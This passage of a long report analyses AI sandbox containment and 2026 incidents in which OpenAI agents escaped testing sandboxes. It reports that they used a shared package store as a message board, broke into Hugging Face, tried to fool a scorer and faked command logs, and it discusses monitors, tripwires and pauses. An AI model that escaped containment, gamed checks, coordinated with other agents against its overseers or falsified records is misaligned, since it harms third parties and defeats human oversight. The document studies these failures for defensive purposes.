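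The guarantee applies to a real agent only if everything it can do to the outside world goes through the verified list of actions. If the agent can also reach the network directly, or exploit a flaw in the operating system, it can escape even though the proof is correct. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified software inside an ordinary sandbox.

The list of actions also has to be narrow. Many programming agents use a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent types. If "run a shell command" is on the list, the proof shows only that the agent's commands go through the shell, which is no protection. Isolation scored low on scalability for a similar reason, since the agents people find most useful have the widest powers. PocketFlow had only four types of action, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on a framework with dozens.

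A rule can also be true and useless. "Every file that the agent has read is inside the workspace" is true if the list of files is empty, even if it is empty because the software fails to add anything to it. In the experiments, a template for the safety rules did not fit one of the agents, and a Claude model that could see the agent's code left the relevant entry blank. The rule about that entry was then automatically true, and the specification passed all the quality checks. Those checks tested for empty proofs and for proofs that still passed after someone introduced an error, but they did not cover this part of the specification. Moon and Varshney say a further check is needed.

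The proof does not cover persuasion. The container can check that a message goes to an approved person, but not whether the message is true or manipulative. The proof also does not cover harmful instructions hidden in files the agent is allowed to write.

Even the rules that Moon and Varshney did prove apply to a mathematical model of the software. Dafny produces the Python program that runs, and when the researchers tested that program with permitted and forbidden actions, it refused all the forbidden ones. But the model leaves out timing, hardware faults and the effects of several processes running at once, so a covert channel that depends on timing could exist without contradicting the proof.

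As Moon and Varshney say, greater capability doesn't weaken the guarantee their theorem provides. In practice, though, a more capable AI is more likely to find one of the remaining gaps, which are the only ways out. The proof still helps engineers know where to look for them.

### Checking the code underneath

A sandbox usually depends on a lot of ordinary code in languages such as C, where small arithmetic mistakes can have serious consequences. After Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sandbox, *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, April 2026) proposed searching this code for such mistakes before putting an AI system in the sandbox.

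A 32-bit number can't exceed 2³² − 1, and larger results wrap around to zero. Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes of memory for each of n items. If n is 2²⁸, it needs

16 × 2²⁸ = 2³² bytes,

but the computer stores this as zero. The program reserves no memory, then writes four gigabytes of data over whatever was there. If the program first checks that n is at most 2²⁸ − 1, the largest possible result is 2³² − 16, which fits.

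Blain's tool, COBALT, turns each suspicious calculation into a logical formula for Z3, a program that solves such formulas. Z3 either finds numbers that cause the mistake or proves that none exist within the stated limits. Testing a few thousand values could easily miss one that causes the mistake, whereas Z3 accounts for every value within those limits.

COBALT found flaws in the encryption library wolfSSL, the messaging program Mosquitto and two NASA software frameworks. wolfSSL's developers fixed theirs, and Mosquitto's maintainers acknowledged the report. None of these programs is an AI sandbox. Blain had no access to the code of the sandbox that Mythos escaped from, and Anthropic has not said what kind of flaw was involved, so the suggestion that COBALT would have caught it is a guess. The tool looks for only a few kinds of mistake, and because it examines short extracts, it may report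 a problem that a check elsewhere in the program already prevents. Blain's company works in formal verification and stands to gain from the conclusion that AI developers need it.

Amazon has gone much further with one layer of isolation. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced a verified program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on some of Amazon's newest cloud servers. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the proof shows that no unauthorised party can read or alter a virtual machine's private data, and that the verified requests from virtual machines to the engine have their specified effects. Moon and Varshney had treated the virtual machine layer as one that engineers could only inspect and test. This work suggests that a large company can formally verify important parts of it too, at least if engineers design the software for proof from the start.

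Most proofs cover a program's source code, which a compiler then translates into instructions for the processor. A mistake in the compiler could introduce a flaw that the proof doesn't cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about the translated instructions of a complete program running on Linux. This proof doesn't require the compiler to be correct, but it still depends on an accurate description of the processor and of Linux.

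Leip's team used frontier models with expert human guidance, and Moon and Varshney also left much of the writing to AI. If AI systems write the proofs about their own containers, people need a way to check those proofs without trusting the writer. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and the researchers assumed any of it might be wrong or an attempt to cheat. A small, trusted program checks every theorem, so a false proof should fail however persuasive it looks. Some of the protective tools around that program ran under the agents' user account, though. They stopped the attacks the researchers tried, but an agent that set out to disable them might have succeeded.

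## What the escapes of 2026 showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking anyone without authorisation. The incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a long technical report and let outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning.

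### The boundary at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, from a target program using only one specified flaw. OpenAI ran each agent's commands in a separate container without direct internet access, and most agents had no permitted way to contact one another.

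The sandboxes could all reach the internal package store, which had its own internet connection, and many of them logged in to it with the same credential. The rules against going online and contacting other agents therefore both depended on this one service.

The containers were also weak. On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls, the second layer of containment, blocked the connection, but the agent got out through the package store instead.

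### From the first signs to disclosure

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to get online through the package store, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the store became a message board. The shared credential already let them write to the store, so they didn't need to break into anything.

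| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message in the package store |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
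| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashes the store. OpenAI finds evidence of a break-in and takes the store offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents get back online and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert starts an investigation |
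| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

OpenAI's staff had three good opportunities to stop this before anyone outside the company was seriously harmed: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Each time, somebody saw part of the problem. The responders on 27 June had identified the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a break-in at one service, repaired that service and restarted the tests. Rebuilding the store happened to erase the messages, but the agents had a new board the day after testing resumed.

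Fifty-five days passed between the first internet access through the store and the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found them through an alert about its own network, which agents had also been attacking.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, calls the July repair a band-aid in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He points out that OpenAI rebuilt the store without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. OpenAI's report confirms that agents used a recent, publicly known kernel flaw when they took over the machine on 19 July.

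### Why the agents kept going

Many of the ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that could do their task had little reason to look for help. The ones that couldn't kept trying, and OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent reason, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox and join the board.

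Within hours of setting up the July board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. They could have passed by submitting it. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

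In its own account, which thezvi quotes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Hugging Face also concludes that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat. As in the 2016 Super Mario example, nobody had to give the agents a hostile goal.

Training had probably encouraged the escapes. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that this sort of probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Severe cases of unauthorised communication had also increased. OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of training in which models were supposed to work together, using a tool provided for that. The subtitle of Understanding AI's *Labs are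 struggling to keep frontier models under control* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have accidentally trained their models to become better hackers. The training records fit that suggestion, at least for OpenAI.

### What the outside inquiry found

OpenAI invited three AI safety researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

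The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents near the end of their runs for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. A lone agent would have had no reason to try such an experiment, but the results helped the rest of the group.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped on the grounds that it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and resumed. A few agents refused outright, including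 one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left the board.

The inquiry also bears on whether a container's logs can be trusted. The agents developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had used it, though only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. It may only mean that no agent altered a log after the fact, which agrees with what the researchers found. But the researchers give an example of a transcript that contains a false output, so their account is more convincing on this point. The agents always said they aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but a person relying on the same transcript could still have been misled.

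### The limits of the inquiry

OpenAI limited the researchers to events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. It also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, could not run the main model, and had to ask OpenAI for data because they had no direct access to its systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it let them print only 30 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. They say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

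The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made several mistakes, and one described a plainly deceptive action without making the deception clear. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

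The researchers took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some judgements in drafting and editing. Neither fact gives much reason to doubt the main figures, which come from a message archive and transcripts that cover most of the activity. But the researchers couldn't assess how well OpenAI handled the incident, because they weren't allowed to examine that question.

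### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI tests a model's hacking ability without the filters it applies to customers' requests, because they would block the test. For this evaluation, it had also left out other protections that would not have interfered as directly, including the instructions that tell its commercial agents to stay within bounds and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models during training, but not in these tests.

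In preliminary experiments after the incident, the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's products made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it knew about this incident. It also assumes that somebody would have acted on the alert, but on 27 June the run continued even though responders had an alert and a correct explanation of it.

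### How OpenAI changed its isolation

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outgoing connections from the affected research sandboxes, required them to run in microVMs, and cut them off from the package store. Under the more permanent design it has since described, high-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two separate sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. The code may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except that some tasks can use a tightly controlled service that supplies cached web content. Neither the code nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share, and regularly using its own models to attack the new arrangement.

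Banning indirect routes is the most important of these changes, since the old sandboxes had no direct connection either. Two separate sets of controls should also help, if no single service can open both. But these are OpenAI's own descriptions, and some of the work was unfinished when it published them in August. Green reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in late September, after an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's address directory. OpenAI therefore still had at least one indirect route to close, whether or not the new controls covered that agent's sandbox.

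### Misconfigured tests and requested escapes

Several other agents reached the internet that summer because someone had left the connection on. In an account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic attributes its three incidents to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Claude attacked real organisations, one of them because it had the same name as a fictional company in the test. In the most worrying case, Claude published a malicious software package on a public site. Automated scanners removed it within an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems.

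The earliest of these incidents happened in April. The evidence was in Anthropic's records, but nobody looked for it until July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to check.

OpenAI had a similar accident with Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that a mistake in its setup had given models internet access during a test. The name of the fictional target was also a real web address, and a model attacked the real site. OpenAI stresses that this was a misconfiguration, not a sophisticated escape. Meta then confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a test. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. When several developers use the same outside tester, its mistakes can affect all of them.

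CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes what an agent can reach from what it may do once it gets there. The failure in AISI's tests was in what the agents did with their access. They had permission to use the internet, so they were able to deceive strangers without breaking through any barrier.

| How the agent got outside | Cases | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Testers left the internet on by mistake | Anthropic's three incidents; OpenAI's and Meta's models at Irregular | Trying a forbidden connection before each run |
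| Testers allowed internet access, and the agent misused it | AISI | Narrower permissions and closer supervision |
| Agents found flaws in the container | OpenAI and Hugging Face | No indirect route to the internet; stopping the run in June |
| Testers asked for an escape | Dinaburg's virtual machine; AISI's SandboxEscapeBench | Nothing, since the escape was the purpose of the test |

The incidents often called escapes are evidence of different things. The misconfigured tests show that models will attack real systems when they have been told that everything in reach is part of an exercise, but they provide little evidence about whether those models could break out of a sound container. A requested escape shows that a model can break out of a particular container, but not that it would do so unasked. The Hugging Face incident is more serious because it showed both the ability and the willingness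 to break out.

### What OpenAI disclosed later

On 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described a different problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an internal model for long tasks had taken unwanted actions that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access to the model, then restored limited access with new monitoring.

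In September, the public learned that OpenAI agents had also used an old German-language wiki as a message board. In late May, they had posed as one of its human administrators by registering a nearly identical username. The journalist Glyn Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months. Moody also objects to calling such agents "rogue", because the word suggests a rebellious character and obscures the practical problems.

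OpenAI then adopted a framework for disclosing incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under it. Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these as critical, but did not find or disclose them until months after they happened.

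These reports partly reflect OpenAI's greater openness, so they don't show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than other companies' do, since a developer that never searches its records will have nothing to disclose. The delays are harder to excuse, because a container is supposed to give its developers time to react, and they can't use that time if they learn of an escape months later.

### Whether hardening sandboxes can work

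After working on the inquiry, Cotra told Axios that focusing only on the security of test environments is a "losing battle". She argued that a developer can strengthen its sandboxes, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motivations, they will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. She wants AI companies, researchers and governments to work out how to train models that are not motivated to cheat, and to agree on minimum standards for every company.

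Many security specialists saw the escapes as ordinary security failures. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek wrote that an open-weight model from 2025 could do the same in most networks if it had suitable software around it. He thought the escape surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes". Alderson, who writes about software, blames loose configuration and thinks the escapes may reflect how AI companies regard security. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between this view and that of AI safety researchers, who have mostly seen a crisis of alignment.

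There is strong evidence that the escapes were ordinary security failures. OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same credential, left a published flaw unfixed and restarted a test that had just led to a break-in on its own systems. Wrong settings caused all five accidents at Anthropic, Meta and Irregular. A competent security team could have prevented most of this with decades-old methods.

Even so, better security maintenance might not have contained the agents. They repeatedly found previously unknown flaws in the package store, including new ones after the July repairs. Ptacek also made his comment before OpenAI had published these details. In Dinaburg's experiment, GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped even from a fully updated virtual machine. Security expert Bruce Schneier introduced that result with the words "It won't work" in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

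A rough formula shows what the two sides disagree about. When the numbers are small, the chance of an escape in one run is about

m × n × q,

where m is the chance that the agent tries to get out, n is the number of flaws it could use, and q is its chance of finding any one of them. Suppose that a developer removes a third of the flaws every six months, while each new generation of models doubles q. The risk is then multiplied by

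2/3 × 2 = 4/3

every half-year, and it triples in two years despite all the repairs. This is Cotra's losing battle. If the developer removed more than half of the flaws each time, the risk would fall. Nobody has measured these rates. Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws, and they have the advantage of being able to read their own code and repair it before a test starts.

The formula also shows why motivation matters. Suppose that better training and instructions cut m by a factor of 100, similar to the reduction in OpenAI's experiments. If q doubled every six months and nobody repaired anything, the gain would last a little over three years. With the repairs above, it would last about eight. Hardening alone may well be a losing battle, as Cotra says, but it can make a gain in alignment last more than twice as long.

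A hundredfold reduction in m may be hard to rely on. The ExploitGym agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, but they put enormous effort into getting around them. A developer also can't be sure that a model that stays within bounds during tests would still do so when it noticed a real chance to escape.

This argument is much older than sandboxes for AI agents. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, who thought confinement "intrinsically impractical", asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. The prisoner would have years to plan an escape in the time it took the captors to begin reacting. The July agents were not nearly that fast, but there were many of them. If each of the 700 attackers worked for one day, together they did almost two years of work, and OpenAI took a week to find out.

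Babcock and colleagues defended containment only as a temporary tool for testing. The events of 2026 only partly support this claim. OpenAI's tests did reveal things it needed to know, including how its training had rewarded cheating. But some of that knowledge came from a test that harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. A container is useful for testing only if the developer watches it closely and it holds until someone can end the run.

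The defence also applies only to testing, whereas many agents now work for ordinary users. Green, quoted by Willison, notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package store, and that these changed the recipients' behaviour. He writes that replacing the store with email or shared documents would provide the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. No one had seen such a worm in the wild when he wrote this. OpenAI could cut its research sandboxes off from the package store, but a company can't cut its agents off from email if their job is to answer it.

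## When to stop a run and when to resume

A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm two weeks before the company's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, but the run continued. Containment can give developers time to stop a dangerous run, but a person or a program still has to stop it. If models become too capable for their containers, a developer can also slow or stop its whole model development programme until the containers are strong enough.

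### Tripwires

A tripwire can end a run without waiting for a person to decide. A simple one is a decoy, such as a password file that no legitimate task requires. An agent that opens the file is probably looking for a way around its limits, so the software ends the run.

Some tripwires monitor a system's plans. A language model usually writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts. Another program can search this text for signs that the model intends to leave its sandbox, which can stop an attack before it starts. In July, many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so a program searching their reasoning could have found many warning signs.

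But a model's written reasoning may not match its real aims, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Training can make this worse, because a model that loses points for suspicious reasoning may learn to write innocent reasoning without changing its behavior. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make this less likely.

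Other tripwires monitor execution, meaning the commands a system runs, the files it opens and the connections it makes. They can detect a connection to a forbidden address regardless of what the agent wrote beforehand. But they trigger only after the system has begun to act, and they may miss a harmful action that looks like ordinary work. They also need records that the agent can't falsify, and the July agents had found a way to falsify theirs.

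OpenAI now uses both methods, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every word or part of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power but examine the model's reasoning and actions together. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as running the models.

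### What false alarms cost

Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even an accurate tripwire will mostly raise false alarms. Anthropic traced its incidents to six runs out of 141,006. Suppose a tripwire caught all six but also went off in 1% of the harmless runs. It would raise about 1,410 false alarms, and only one alarm in 236 would be real. Checking each alarm for half an hour would take one person about four months of full-time work.

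A second check makes this manageable. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, staff handle about 20 alarms, six of them real. In practice, any check will sometimes dismiss a real alarm.

It can be right to stop a run even if the alarm is probably false. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if

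p × H > C.

Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If that were the only harm and one alarm in 236 were real, stopping would be worth roughly $17,000 to $64,000 per alarm. The damage to Hugging Face, and the chance of something much worse, would raise these figures. A short pause in a small evaluation costs well under this, but a long pause in a company's largest training run may cost more.

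False alarms also affect customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before Astra's release, warns that the model's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cybersecurity work and long-running tasks. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and let the agent continue. This is convenient, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants the task finished. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests of this kind.

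### The 30-minute rule

When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Uncertainty is therefore now a reason to stop. Under this rule, the alarm on 27 June should have ended the run that day, because it was real and so nobody could have shown that it was false. This assumes the system would have given it the highest priority, because the rule covers only highest-priority alarms.

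Half an hour is also a long time for a large group of agents. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors noticing a problem, so an hour may pass before anyone has to act. In that time, 700 agents could do as much work as one agent could in 29 days. Attempts to stop them may fail too. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch didn't work during another escape in September.

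OpenAI's rule specifies when the three teams should stop an activity, but not who may restart it. Restarting needs a stricter rule than stopping, because an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time, while a premature restart can let an attack continue, as happened in July. It would be sensible to let any one team stop a run, but require all three, and someone from outside the project, to agree before it resumes.

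### Promises to pause

Developers have also promised to stop whole programmes if their models reach certain levels of danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first prominent promise of this kind, committed the company to pausing training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them.

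Competition weakened these promises. In 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

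The argument is reasonable, and similar to the argument against one country stopping alone, but it leaves very little of the original promise. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that will pause only when it has a clear lead may never have to pause.

### The first pause at OpenAI

OpenAI's thresholds began to affect its work in August. Its framework rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, then unreleased.

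By 1 September, OpenAI was sure that Astra met the threshold. In one expert-led test, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. A model with this ability needs a stronger container, so a capability test may also show that the developer's existing containers are no longer strong enough.

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development because of safety concerns.

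Forlini also reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold, to allow time for further safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. When it announced the two-week pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of other work on Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI moved safety research to the more secure environments first.

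The company said that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no total. (The estimate of $4 million to $15 million covers the investigation, not the pause.)

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. It had used the delay to study how models behaved in smaller runs. It has also published some tests of Astra's behaviour. In one, researchers gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and placed decoys in the surrounding system to see whether the models would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried to reach them. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the block.

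These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out rare failures. Even if OpenAI ran the decoy test 300 times and saw no attacks, Astra could still attack the decoys in up to about 1% of runs, and Anthropic's incidents were much rarer than that. Astra might also have recognised the decoys as a test.

### The second pause

On 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, an agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's DNS filters. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent was doing a search task and should have seen only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all other use of them with tools. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) notes that the improvements made after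 the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

OpenAI's explanation shows how a developer can use a safety case to decide when to stop a run. The company wrote that its safety case had assumed the model "could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, so the safety case no longer justified the run, even though the agent had apparently done little damage. A developer who waits for serious harm before stopping will usually stop much later.

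OpenAI said that before resuming, it would confirm that it had closed the gap, then have people attack the system again. The second condition matters more, because a system with one gap closed may still have others. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

### Proposals to slow the whole industry

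When one company pauses, its competitors can catch up. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not call for an immediate halt. In August, Pachocki also called for tools to coordinate pacing between companies and between countries.

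Amodei called for a slowdown in September. He thought that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer and that risk prevention needed time to keep up, but he considers halting AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he proposes a law that would require developers to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. The law would also require outside testing, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

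The most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, which gives safety research a two-week head start. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, although it said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues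 in the company's systems.

Two analyses estimate how much waiting periods would delay later milestones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's projections for two of them. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
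|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The total delay can be longer than one wait because each new generation of models adds another. But it is less than the sum of the waits, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each one. Both sets of estimates rely on the same group's modelling, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large.

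A six-week delay in training looks even less effective. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial", which is fair for a company whose rivals are a few months behind. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

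Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, his waiting period would provide about four months. Anthropic has promised only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the statistician Olle Häggström considers this far too short and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to become extremely capable, in which case 14 days for each would add up to 84 days at most.

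The short wait may still be useful practice, because a company that has never kept a new model out of its research would find a longer wait harder to organise. Lifland makes this point too, but thinks that a slowdown of many years is necessary and that the United States can't achieve one without an agreement with China. The American government shows little interest in slowing down. Condon reports that President Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers with China, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

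### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests instead of the public's. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan has met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

The charge is plausible on its face. Anthropic has one of the best models in the world, and a rule that slows every company near the frontier could help it keep that position. A large company can also pay for assessments and outside testing more easily than a new competitor.

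Several details of the plan suggest that Anthropic isn't trying to write comfortable rules for itself. The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small developers would avoid most of the burden. A waiting period also restricts whichever company has just built the best model, which is often Anthropic. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company seeking comfortable rules would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

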